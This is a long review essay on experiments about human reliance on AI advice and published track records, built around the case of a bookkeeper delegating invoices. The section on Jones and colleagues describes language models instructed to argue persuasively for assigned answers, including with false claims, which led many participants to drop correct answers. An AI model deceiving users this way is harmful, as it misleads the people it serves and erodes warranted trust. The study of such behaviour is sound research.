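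That second result suggests that publishing a mediocre record may not make users more cautious. People who hear no figure may already assume an accuracy of something like 60% or 70%, or 60% may not sound bad to users. The differences were also small in absolute terms. In He and colleagues' summary of these results, people who heard no figure agreed with the model about 75% of the time and switched to its answer in about 30% of disagreements. A stated accuracy of 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%.

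Half the participants earned ten cents for each correct answer on top of a flat $1.50, and the bonus made no detectable difference. But ten cents is a very small stake, and Yin and colleagues warn against applying the result to doctors making life-or-death decisions. It also may not apply to the bookkeeper if each of her mistakes costs the firm a few hundred dollars.

### What people do after seeing twenty results

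Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's for the first twenty dates. They got no feedback on individual dates. Other experiments study what happens when people see successes and failures one by one. In the first experiment, the model's score was 80% for everyone.

The stated figure still had an effect after that, but a much smaller one. Its η² fell from 3.6% to 0.7% for the agreement fraction and from 6.1% to 1.4% for the switch fraction. People who had heard 70% no longer switched detectably less than people who had heard 90% or 95%. Nearly all the remaining differences were between people who had heard 60% and people who had heard 90% or more.

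The other two experiments varied the score on the halfway screen.

| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy at halfway | Effect of the stated figure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | none, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Smaller than before, but present |
| 2, first part | 757 in both parts | 60% or 90% | 55% | Not detectable |
| 2, second part | | 60% or 90% | 100% | Present |
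| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Present at all three levels |

In the second experiment, people who learned that the model had got only 11 of 20 right behaved the same afterwards whether they had first been told its accuracy was 60% or 90%. In the third, the stated figure still affected people's behaviour after an equally poor score. Yin and colleagues suspect that the difference arose because the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%. If so, poor results reduce the stated figure's effect without eliminating it, and the second experiment was too small to detect the remaining effect.

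The third experiment also isolates the effect of observed accuracy. The second couldn't do this, because its two parts used different dates. In the third, all six groups saw identical predictions in the second half, and 80% of them were right. People who had seen a better score at halfway followed the model more, whatever accuracy they had been told at the start. This did not help those who had seen 55%, because they relied less on a model that had become more accurate. The researchers had chosen the first twenty dates to produce that score, and participants had no way of knowing that the dates were unrepresentative.

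### The model's score beside one's own

Yin and colleagues used data from their first two experiments to examine why the halfway screen changed people's behaviour, in an analysis they call exploratory. People might compare the model's observed accuracy with its stated accuracy and trust it less if it falls short. They might also compare their own score with the stated accuracy, or with the model's observed accuracy, and in the latter case follow the model more if it has done better than they have.

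In the first experiment, the agreement fraction rose in all ten groups, including those that had heard 90% or 95% and then saw 80%. Under the first idea, those groups should have followed the model less. To separate the other two ideas, Yin and colleagues picked out the people whose own score was above the stated accuracy but below the observed 80%. If these people had compared themselves with the stated figure, they should have decided that they were the better judges. But among the 146 of them who had heard 60%, the switch fraction rose by 15 percentage points in the group without bonuses and 11 points in the group with bonuses. The remaining explanation is that people compared their own score with the model's observed score.

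One group was an exception: people who had been told the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55%, and scored even lower themselves. According to this account, they should have followed the model more, but they did not. Yin and colleagues think the large gap between the stated accuracy and the model's score may have offset the effect of people comparing that score with their own.

The evidence for this account is suggestive at best. The account also predicts that people who beat the model will follow it less, but only 68 of the 1,994 participants did as well as the model in the first half, too few to test this well. Every participant saw the halfway screen, so some of the rise could have come from tiredness or from getting used to the model. A group without the screen would have shown how much.

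Still, comparing the two scores is sensible, and most people can't do it because they have never kept their own. The bookkeeper may know that the agent gets 90% of invoices right but not whether she gets 85% or 98% right herself. Yin and colleagues suggest asking users to try the task before they start using a model. For her, that would mean having somebody check a sample of her past invoices.

### Accuracy against confidence

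A user may see both an accuracy figure for the whole system and a confidence score on each prediction, and one can be high while the other is low. Rechkemmer and Yin gave the speed-dating task to 1,224 people in eight groups, using a 2 × 2 × 2 design. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, the observed accuracy at the halfway point was 55% or 95%, and the model's confidence scores were either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1. In the second half, all eight groups saw the same 20 yes-or-no predictions, 16 of which were correct.

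The table shows the effect of each kind of information in that second half as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Measure | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction is correct | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | none found | 0.15 | 0.35 |
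| Switch fraction | none found | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Trust reported at the end | none found | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be correct, but didn't make people follow them more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people take an accuracy figure as a fact and a confidence score as an estimate. They also point out that participants rated each prediction's chance of being correct on the same 0-to-1 scale as the confidence score, so some may have stayed close to the score they were shown.

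I would not conclude from this that confidence scores are useless, and the design gives two reasons for caution.

The analysis compares people who saw a high-confidence model with people who saw a low-confidence one, so it doesn't show whether people follow a single model's high-confidence predictions more than its low-confidence ones. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, people did follow the high-confidence predictions more. On the forty dates, confidence correlated clearly with correctness for only one of the four models, so people who ignored it usually lost little.

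The stated figure affected behaviour, but much less than it should have. Among people whose model turned out to score 55%, being told it was 90% accurate rather than 60% raised the switch fraction in the first half by 5.5 percentage points. A participant who is right 60% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the model's, has no general reason to prefer the model's answer to her own if it is also right 60% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, it is right in 86% of their disagreements, so she should nearly always switch. Participants had not yet seen anything that contradicted the 90%, so most of them were either discounting it or overestimating their own accuracy.

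Observed accuracy had the largest effect on behaviour. Rechkemmer and Yin say that relying on it so heavily can "potentially be irrational", because the score came from only twenty predictions. Twenty predictions do give an imprecise estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for 11 successes in 20 is 34% to 74%. If the "large data set" behind a stated accuracy of 90% contained 500 people, as in the earlier experiments, pooling it with those twenty results would lower the estimate only to 88.7%.

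But pooling assumes that the new cases are like the old ones, and 11 out of 20 is evidence that they aren't. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 sets of 20. A participant who saw that result could reasonably conclude that the 90% didn't apply to her cases and rely on what she had seen. The case for calling participants irrational is stronger when stated and observed accuracy roughly agree, because twenty more results then add little information. Comparing effect sizes doesn't settle whether participants were irrational either, because observed accuracy varied by 40 points and stated accuracy by only 30.

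### Explaining what 75% means

Perhaps people make too little use of an accuracy figure because they don't understand it. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 281 people, who decided whether to approve loan applications based on twelve facts such as income and credit history. One group saw only an AI system's advice. A second was also told that the system was 75% accurate. A third got the same figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or French train timetables.

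Stating the accuracy did not detectably change the agreement fraction or the switch fraction. This fits the speed-dating results, where stating an accuracy of 70% had no more effect than stating none. On the loans, people who saw only the advice got 54% right, people who also saw the 75% accuracy figure got 55%, and those who got an analogy got 48%. The system was right on seven of the ten loans, so anyone who always followed it would have beaten all three averages.

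People who knew the subject of their analogy felt that they understood the system better, but they relied on it no more appropriately. Some people already had opinions about the subject that could affect how they took the analogy. One participant thought that weather forecasts were wrong most of the time and found the comparison ironic. To check whether such attitudes had distorted the result, He and colleagues ran a second study in which 248 people each saw all three analogies. These people trusted the vaccine more than the trains, and were far more familiar with it, but they relied on the system about as much with each analogy.

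Self-rated skill with numbers also explained little. People who rated themselves low agreed with the system in 71% of their answers, compared with 69% for people who rated themselves high, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Do people overrate their own skill?

He and colleagues infer that the participants understood the 75% figure well enough but thought they could do better. This is plausible, because almost anyone who felt competent at this task was overrating themselves. In a pilot without advice, twenty people got only 43% of the loans right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

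This explanation is untested, because the studies did not ask people how well they thought they were doing. It also fits badly with the mistakes counted by He and colleagues. People who overrate themselves should mostly go wrong by rejecting good advice, but in about half of the mistakes the person's final answer matched the system's wrong one. The system was wrong on only three loans in ten. Combined with people's overall accuracy, these figures imply that people ended up with the system's answer on roughly four-fifths of the loans it got wrong and only two-thirds of those it got right.

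This doesn't refute the explanation, because some of those shared mistakes did not come from reliance. A person who had already chosen the wrong answer would have no reason to change it after seeing advice that matched. But it means that a lower opinion of their own ability would have solved only part of the problem, because participants also had trouble telling the system's good advice from its bad advice.

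The effect of the halfway screen in the speed-dating experiments is consistent with people overrating themselves, since most of them learned from it that the model had scored higher than they had. But the screen showed both scores at once. A better test would show some people only their own score, some only the model's, and some both. If people overrate themselves, seeing their own score should be enough to make them follow the model more.

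There is another possible cause, which is that people discount high percentages. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. According to it, people treat a probability p as though it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues take the value γ = 0.71 from a survey of Americans. At that value, people treat a probability of 90% as if it were 79%, and 75% as if it were 64%. If they read accuracy figures the same way, a 75% accurate system would seem only modestly better than a guess, even to someone with a realistic view of her own ability.

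Nizri and colleagues tested the idea on probabilities for single cases rather than on an overall record. In one experiment, 150 people saw a forecast of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people saw the chance that a borrower would repay and said how likely they were to approve the loan. Some participants saw a model's raw output and others saw calibrated probabilities, meaning that it rained on about 80% of the days marked 80%. For a further group, the researchers also applied the formula roughly in reverse to the calibrated probabilities, so that an 80% chance appeared as a higher number that people would perceive as 80%.

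Calibration alone changed neither people's reported trust nor how closely their decisions tracked the predictions. In both experiments, reversing the formula as well made decisions track the predictions more closely than calibration alone did, but reported trust still didn't change. The null result for calibration is not very surprising, because each group had 30 or 35 people and the raw probabilities were off by only 6 to 9 percentage points on average, which people would have struggled to notice.

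The result for the reversed formula suggests that people under-react to the numbers they see. But correcting for this in a published track record would be risky. A seller who printed 90% for a system that is right 80% of the time could claim to be helping users, and anyone who used the printed figure in a calculation would get the wrong answer.

### A stated record for a language model

The systems in the studies above were small models built for one kind of prediction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a general language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each visual puzzle, 27 master's students saw eight panels of shapes and chose the missing ninth from eight options. Each student worked with Claude's answers for half the session and with those of DCNet, an image model trained on such puzzles, for the other half. The students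 were told that the AI had been correct about 76% of the time in the past.

The students got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. A reader comparing 49.8% with the AI's 76% might conclude that the students made poor use of good advice.

However, the 76% is a poor yardstick because it combines two quite different records, 87.9% for DCNet on a standard test and 10 out of 16 puzzles for Claude. It was too low for the half of the session in which students used DCNet and probably too high for the half in which they used Claude, although 16 puzzles are too few to judge Claude's accuracy well.

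The puzzles on which students and AI disagreed were also harder for the AI. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 answers in which a student had first disagreed with the AI. The percentages they report imply that the AI was right in about 108 of these, or 52%. The students got about 50% right, so following the AI more often would have gained them almost nothing, even if they had always switched to its answer. They could have gained a good deal by choosing better when to follow it, since they were right on only a third of the puzzles that the AI got wrong.

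The study offers some support for the idea that self-confidence makes people less likely to rely on AI. Students who rated their confidence in their first answer 1 out of 5 switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who gave a rating of 5. The link remained after Cohen and colleagues controlled for whether the student's first answer and the AI's answer were correct. The average rating before any help was 3.66, which looks high for people who were right 37% of the time, though a rating of 3.66 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

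Every student heard the same 76%, so these results don't show whether hearing the figure changed how often students followed the AI. To find out, Cohen and colleagues would have needed a group that heard a different figure or none, as in the speed-dating experiments.

The students, like the participants in the speed-dating and loan studies, gave their own answer before deciding what to do with the AI's. A bookkeeper who lets an agent post invoices by itself has no answer of her own to compare. She reads the record once, perhaps on a sales page, and then decides whether to hand over a month's work. The closest parallel is the first half of the speed-dating experiments, before the halfway screen, when the stated figure had its largest effect, but those participants could still compare each prediction with their own impression of the date. An experiment closer to her situation would ask people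 who do the job for a living to delegate a whole batch based only on the record, and would charge them for every failure. The figure might influence people much more in that setting, and if so, an inflated one would do more damage.

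## Experiments in which people see the record build up

A bookkeeper with no published record of an agent could still judge it from her own experience, since a few hundred invoices would give her a record of its performance on exactly her kind of work. But she can count only the successes and failures she finds out about. In the speed-dating experiments, people got one summary score of the system's performance halfway through. In other experiments, researchers either let people see after each answer whether the system was right or withheld this. Most of the systems again only gave advice, but in one study agents answered for their users.

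### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and students in the first two experiments got only 49% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. Except in part of the last experiment, the adviser was a language model (GPT-4.5, and later GPT-5). The researchers had instructed it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, using false claims if necessary.

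The adviser built its record in the first four conversations. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed adviser in two and an unhelpful adviser in none. Each agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice, so participants couldn't tell a helpful adviser from an unhelpful one by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, every adviser argued against the participant's first answer.

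Participants who received feedback saw the right answer after each conversation, and the others never did. The table gives the switch fraction for the single question in the fifth conversation, which is the share of people who changed to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Fifth question | After helpful advice | After mixed advice | After unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
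| 1 | 123 | Yes | Unsure of own answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | Unsure of own answer | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 106 | Yes | Sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | 97 | No | Sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | 103 | Yes | Sure and right | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | 114 | No | Sure and right | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, language model | 140 | Yes | Sure, right half the time | 90% | 55% | – |
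| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | Sure, right half the time | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, people who saw the right answers followed the helpful adviser much more than the unhelpful one. Even so, 61% switched to the unhelpful adviser's answer on the fifth question, though they had just seen it fail four times out of four and rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. Some of them would have switched anyway because they felt unsure about the question. Jones and colleagues put the chance of a random switch at (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in their first answer. This chance averaged 40%, less than the observed 61%, so the unhelpful adviser still had some influence.

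Without feedback, people were equally willing to follow an adviser that had been right four times and one that had been wrong four times.

These two experiments used different students at different times, so the third randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback. It also gave the adviser a harder task. The fifth question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. With feedback, 67% of people gave up their correct answer to follow a helpful adviser, and 21% did so to follow an unhelpful one. Without feedback, 38% followed the helpful adviser and 48% followed the unhelpful one.

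Jones and colleagues present the 67% as people learning to trust helpful models. That is accurate, but all of those people ended up with a wrong answer. Their decision was reasonable on the evidence they had. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and the feedback had just shown these participants two such mistakes of their own. The adviser had been right four times out of four (Wilson interval 51% to 100%). Its record was accurate but did not apply to the fifth conversation, because the researchers had changed the adviser's behaviour.

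The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. With 97 people in the two groups, a rough 95% interval for the benefit of a helpful record runs from −30 to +10 percentage points. That excludes a benefit close to the 46-point difference seen with feedback, but the experiment could have missed a small amount of learning.

### Noticing errors without losing trust

People without feedback did notice some of the adviser's mistakes. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they changed to its answer 81% of the time if it was right but only 48% of the time if it was wrong. In the second experiment, they said afterwards that the helpful adviser had made fewer errors than the unhelpful one, yet they followed both equally in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their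 own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

If that is right, a bookkeeper could correct several of the agent's proposals in a week and still think no worse of it. She might put each disagreement down to taste, or wonder whether the mistake was hers. Knowing the subject may not protect her much. Participants who rated themselves as more expert got more questions right at the start, but they were no better at resisting the adviser.

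The third experiment also replaced the conversation with a single line giving the adviser's answer and no reasons. Fewer people followed these hints, 17% overall compared with 42% for conversations, but feedback had a similar effect. People who had seen the right answers followed hints from a helpful source more than hints from an unhelpful one, while those who hadn't seen them followed both about equally. The simplest explanation is that feedback taught people how reliable the adviser's answers were, and that the arguments separately made those answers more persuasive. The experiment was too small to rule out that conversation also changes how people learn from feedback.

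### Human advisers and language models

The fourth experiment paired some participants with another person instead of a language model, with the same instructions to persuade. All participants got feedback. Across all five conversations, 83% of participants' answers matched the adviser's when it was a language model and 65% when it was a person. These figures include conversations in which the adviser argued for the participant's existing answer, so they are closer to agreement fractions than switch fractions. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before it had any record, 83% of participants advised by the model switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a person.

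A helpful record raised the model's influence in the fifth conversation from 55% to 90%, but the human adviser's only from 45% to 51%. This doesn't show that people ignore other people's records, because the researchers assigned the human advisers an answer to argue for, whether or not they believed it or knew anything about the subject. Even when arguing for the right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with under 5% for the model. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A participant who learned that such an adviser had been right might reasonably have put it down to luck. A fairer comparison would have used human advisers who knew the subject, such as accountants giving advice on accounts.

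Trust in the model mostly started high and fell when people saw it fail. In the first experiment, the share of people switching to the mixed adviser's answer fell from 77% to 54% over the first four conversations, and the share switching to the unhelpful adviser's answer fell from 56% to 35%. The evidence that a good record raises trust is weaker. In the last experiment, reliance on the helpful model rose from 83% to 90%, which could be chance. The model argued for a true answer more often in the first conversations than in later ones. When Jones and colleagues corrected for this in one way, they found a rise from 74% to 90%, but another correction left the rise uncertain.

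Participants had little reason to be careful, since the researchers paid nothing for right answers. Five conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for months of use, and most assistants that mislead people do it by accident rather than on instruction. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university. The last used older participants recruited online but had no group without feedback, so nobody has shown that these more varied participants would also have failed to learn without it.

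### Judging a model by whether it agrees

People who never see the right answers might judge a system by how often it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues had deliberately made agreement useless as a guide in their study. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people use it.

Researchers gave 301 online workers the speed-dating task, with 30 dates and no feedback. For the first 20 dates, people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly given the same answer. The researchers assigned each worker one of three models, which agreed with that majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates. All three models were right on exactly 70% of them. On the last ten dates, which people found hard to judge, the three models gave identical predictions.

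The more a model had agreed with workers, the more they relied on it on the last ten dates. The switch fraction differed by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49) between the 40% and 100% groups, and the difference went in the same direction whether the model's prediction was right or wrong. Workers also thought a model that had agreed with them more was more accurate, although it wasn't.

Agreement can be a good clue. Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether to approve an invoice or hold it back. If the user is right with probability a, the system is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

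A = am + (1 − a)(1 − m), which gives m = (A + a − 1)/(2a − 1).

A bookkeeper who is right 95% of the time and agrees with the agent on 86% of invoices could work out, without being told the answers, that the agent is right 90% of the time. But if she is right only half the time, she can't learn the agent's accuracy this way, because she would agree with it on about half the invoices however accurate it was. Jones and colleagues' participants were in roughly this position.

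The formula also fails when errors are not independent. In Lu and Yin's experiment, the majority answer was right on 70% of the first 20 dates. Someone who was right that often and trusted the formula would infer that the model that agreed with her on 40% of the dates was 25% accurate, and that the one that agreed on 70% was 100% accurate. Both models were right on 70%. Errors could also be shared if the bookkeeper habitually books storage sheds as materials and the agent has learned to do so from her past entries. They would agree on every shed, and she would count each agreement in the agent's favour.

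In a further experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin added a screen after the first 20 dates that showed the model's accuracy on those dates, either 50% or 80%. After that, people relied more on the model with the higher score, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a detectable effect. Lu and Yin see a drawback in this shift away from agreement, because a pattern of agreement can sometimes distinguish a reliable model from an unreliable one with the same score.

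### The argument for a record that others compile

Together, these results support the case for published track records. A user can learn from experience how reliable an agent is only if she finds out whether its outputs were right. In ordinary use she often doesn't, because people ask for help with questions they can't answer themselves. The outcome may also come too late, as with investment advice, or depend on so many other things that she can't credit or blame the agent for it. In these cases, more experience won't correct her reliance. The information has to come from someone who knows the answers, such as a tester with an answer key or an auditor who reviews the work.

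In Jones and colleagues' study, participants learned about the adviser only through their own conversations, and nobody saw a figure based on other people's use. Lu and Yin's accuracy screen was closer to such a figure because it gave people a summary they couldn't have worked out themselves, but it covered the same 20 dates they had just judged. A user who sees a figure measured on other people's tasks has to decide whether it applies to her, and people in the earlier experiments changed their behaviour only a little when they read one.

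A record may also not outweigh a fluent argument. People who had seen four failures themselves still followed the unhelpful adviser 61% of the time when they were unsure. A percentage on a product page would probably have less effect than seeing the failures. So the experiments are stronger evidence that users need outside information than that a published record would meet that need.

If the bookkeeper knows an accountant, it would be cheaper to have them check thirty of the agent's invoices, chosen at random. If 27 are right, the 95% Wilson interval for the agent's accuracy is 74% to 97%. This is imprecise, but it would rule out an agent that is wrong half the time, and it is based on her own invoices.

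### How much one mistake counts

People who get feedback may react too strongly to the failures they see. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether their rewards would depend on the future forecasts of a statistical algorithm or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it than those who had not, and less likely to choose it over a worse human, even if they had seen it beat the human. People also lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after both had made the same mistake.

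This choice is closer to the bookkeeper's decision to hand over invoices than the choices in most experiments are, because participants made one decision for all the coming forecasts instead of weighing each one. The results also show that seeing an accurate record can lead people to make worse decisions, if they notice the errors in it and judge them more strictly than they would a human's.

In the adviser experiments, a mixed record reduced the language model's influence much more than a human adviser's. In the fifth conversation, the model with a mixed record had 35 percentage points less influence than the helpful model, while the difference for human advisers was 6 points. Even so, people followed the language model more than they followed another person. People may well lose confidence quickly in today's language models too, but still follow them often because they start with so much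 trust.

The timing and seriousness of a mistake can also matter. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a classifier's labels for 14 images. Some groups imagined they were looking for military threats, and others imagined they were protecting children on social media. The classifier either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. The false alarm was serious for some groups and minor for others.

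Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.72 when a serious error came at the end and 3.35 when a minor one did. Overall, trust averaged 3.01 after an error at the end and 3.11 after one at the beginning, which is almost the same. The loss of trust came mainly from serious errors at the end of the military task. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

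The 16 groups had about 23 people each, and the evidence that timing matters more for serious errors became weak (p = 0.08) once Freel and colleagues left out participants who had seen no error. Participants rated their trust right after the last image, and someone who had just seen a serious error might have felt calmer a day later. Nobody had to decide whether to use the classifier again.

A track record would show 13 correct out of 14 for every group that saw an error. That removes the effect of order, which is an advantage if the classifier hasn't changed. If the developer replaced the model after the tenth image, the user would be right to give the last four more weight. The figure also doesn't show how serious the error was. It was reasonable for participants to react to severity, because a more serious failure raises the delegation threshold. A record that lists serious errors separately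 would let users take severity into account.

### From tasks seen to tasks not yet seen

Even with perfect feedback, the bookkeeper has to guess how the agent will do on invoices it hasn't handled yet. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to make such guesses the human generalisation function. It describes how someone who has seen a system's answer to one question revises her belief about how the system will do on another. They collected nearly 19,000 examples of these judgements across 79 tasks.

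People's guesses followed patterns regular enough for a language-processing model to predict, but the language models' actual successes often did not follow the same patterns. When mistakes were serious, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it. People who see a strong model answer hard questions well go on to use it for related questions, including some that it gets wrong, whereas they stop using a weak model sooner. The models in that study are now old, so its ranking of them means little today, but the mechanism doesn't depend on a particular model.

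In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that the mismatch arises partly because people expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for AI. They therefore take a failure on an easy task as strong evidence that the system is bad overall, and a success on a hard task as strong evidence that it is good. In the laboratory experiments, this distorted people's beliefs and could lead them to make poor choices about using AI. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users lost trust after answers that seemed less like a person's, although those answers were no more informative about the AI's quality.

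A simple mistake is good evidence about a human assistant's competence. Suppose a competent bookkeeper adds up a column wrongly 1% of the time and an incompetent one 30% of the time. If an employer thinks each equally likely, one wrong total lowers the chance that her new assistant is competent from 50% to 3%. But suppose an agent makes such slips 5% of the time whether or not it is good at classifying invoices. Then a wrong total should not change her opinion of its classifying. To know which case applies, she needs the agent's record on both tasks, which a breakdown by type of task would give her.

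### Quiz teams that could silence an agent

Most participants in these experiments had no special skill and never let the system act. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, who worked with 16 AI agents over 24 games. Some agents called a language model once, and others took several steps to find and check an answer. The teams knew the agents only by nicknames and had no information about their past performance.

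In one part of each game, a moderator read out clues that became gradually easier, and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned ten points, while a wrong one given too early lost five and shut the whole team out of that question. Agents answered without asking anyone. A team could control an agent only by muting it between questions, which silenced it in this part for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues recorded 387 decisions about whether to let an agent play.

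If nobody else on the team would have known the answer, an agent that is right with probability p scores 10p − 5(1 − p) points on average, so the team gains by letting it play whenever p exceeds one third. With strong human players the threshold is higher, because the agent may wrongly answer a question that they would have got right. In the tournaments, 29.4% of the agents' interruptions were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the humans'.

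Teams learned a good deal by watching their agents. They muted agents less when the agents had recently done well, and more on topics where the agents were weaker, such as music and spatial reasoning. Teams also picked their agents from a pool before each round. In the in-person tournament, the pick order correlated at 0.81 with the points the agents earned in this part of the game. The online correlation was 0.60, which could be chance because there were only eight agents. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and together these eight achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every question and answer in advance. That estimate is a little uncertain, because nobody can know whether a human would have answered a question that an agent answered first and got wrong.

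Their timing was worse. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early ones came almost ten questions too soon, or half a game. Gor and colleagues also write that muting came 3.4 questions too early on average, which is hard to reconcile with these shares. In one game, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team asked to mute it at once. A mistake that silly may show that an agent interrupts too soon, or people may infer too much from it.

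Unlike most users of agents, the players knew the subject well, wanted to win, and learned within seconds whether each answer was right. But once they muted the agent, its record stopped growing, as it does when a bookkeeper stops delegating. They could still see its suggestions in another part of the game, but not when it would have interrupted or whether it would have been right. A team that muted an agent too early therefore got no direct evidence that it had done so.

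## Experiments comparing records on similar cases with explanations of the case at hand

The quiz teams muted agents more often on topics where the agents were weak, and the bookkeeper would similarly like to rely less on her agent for the kinds of invoices it handles badly. An overall success rate is the same for every invoice, so she needs information that varies from one to the next. This could be the agent's record on similar cases, or an explanation that shows her those cases. Researchers have tested both, again with systems that leave the final decision to a person.

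### Counting the similar cases

In *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems* (2020), van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues propose a way to turn similar past cases into a single number. Their software stores past cases together with the correct answers. When the system gives advice, the software finds the stored cases closest to the present one and checks whether the same advice would have been correct for each of them. It then calculates

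C = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋),

where W₊ is the total weight of the cases that support the advice and W₋ the total weight of those that contradict it. In the simplest version, every case has a weight of 1. In the other versions, closer cases count for more.

Suppose the agent proposes to book an invoice under "materials", and 8 of the 10 closest past invoices belonged there. Then C = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Because C runs from −1 to 1, a user who reads 0.6 as a 60% chance of being right will underrate the advice, which 80% of the similar invoices support.

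C also isn't quite a track record, because the software stores the correct answers to past cases but not the answers the system gave at the time. C would still be 0.6 if the agent had originally booked six of those ten invoices wrongly, although its similar-input accuracy would be only 40%. C can also be low when the agent's record is good. Suppose the agent notices the word "shed" on a timber merchant's invoice and proposes to book an asset. If the ten closest invoices were all for materials, C is −1, even if the agent has been right every time it departed from the usual category. Counting precedents works best when the measure of similarity captures everything that matters about a case, but then the precedents would give the right answer without the agent.

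Van der Waa and colleagues tested the measure on handwritten digits and on diagnoses of heart disease. It identified correct and incorrect advice about as well as the models' own confidence scores did. The measure was right 87% of the time on a neural network that warns when a ship is likely to drift off course. These tests checked only whether C was positive when the advice was right and negative when it was wrong. They don't show whether advice with a C of 0.9 is right more often than advice with a C of 0.1, which a user would need to know to set a delegation threshold.

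*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) describes a related tool that finds similar past cases for people who check a model's fraud alerts. In experiments with simulated users, the tool often worked best when it judged similarity partly by how much each feature had contributed to the model's output. For the bookkeeper, this would mean comparing invoices partly by how much each detail had affected the agent's decision, not only by supplier and amount.

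### What people say they want

Van der Waa and colleagues interviewed operators who supervise a ship's autopilot, a job in which a late intervention can break the connection to an oil rig. The operators understood the case-based confidence measure better than two alternatives, but at first they preferred the network's raw score. They thought confidence was hard to estimate in their work and expected a good measure to be complicated. When they saw the measures applied to realistic situations, they mostly preferred the case-based explanations. Some still thought the case-based measure was too simple to be accurate on its own and wanted to combine it with the raw score.

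In a separate survey, 40 people imagined a car that advised them to switch on its self-driving mode, and ranked five ways of presenting this advice. They preferred a general summary of past experience to one that also described a specific past case in which the advice had turned out to be wrong. This may not show a preference for records over cases, because the participants may simply have disliked reading about a failure. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and argue that users should see contradictory evidence anyway.

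Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested ways to present explanations that show past cases. Participants also received these explanations well, and information for judging how similar the cases were helped somewhat. Fraud analysts at a large Dutch bank found the alert tool useful and easy to use. These findings don't show that either kind of information improves people's decisions, and van der Waa and colleagues call for experiments to test this.

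### Descriptions of where a model fails

A narrower record can be a description in words instead of a number attached to each case. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people how a model performed on particular kinds of input. This is a group breakdown that users have to remember and apply themselves. In the studies, 225 people detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate, partly because they caught more of the model's failures and partly because they followed it more where it was reliable. Reducing discrimination loss, the loss from following the system on the wrong cases, requires both changes.

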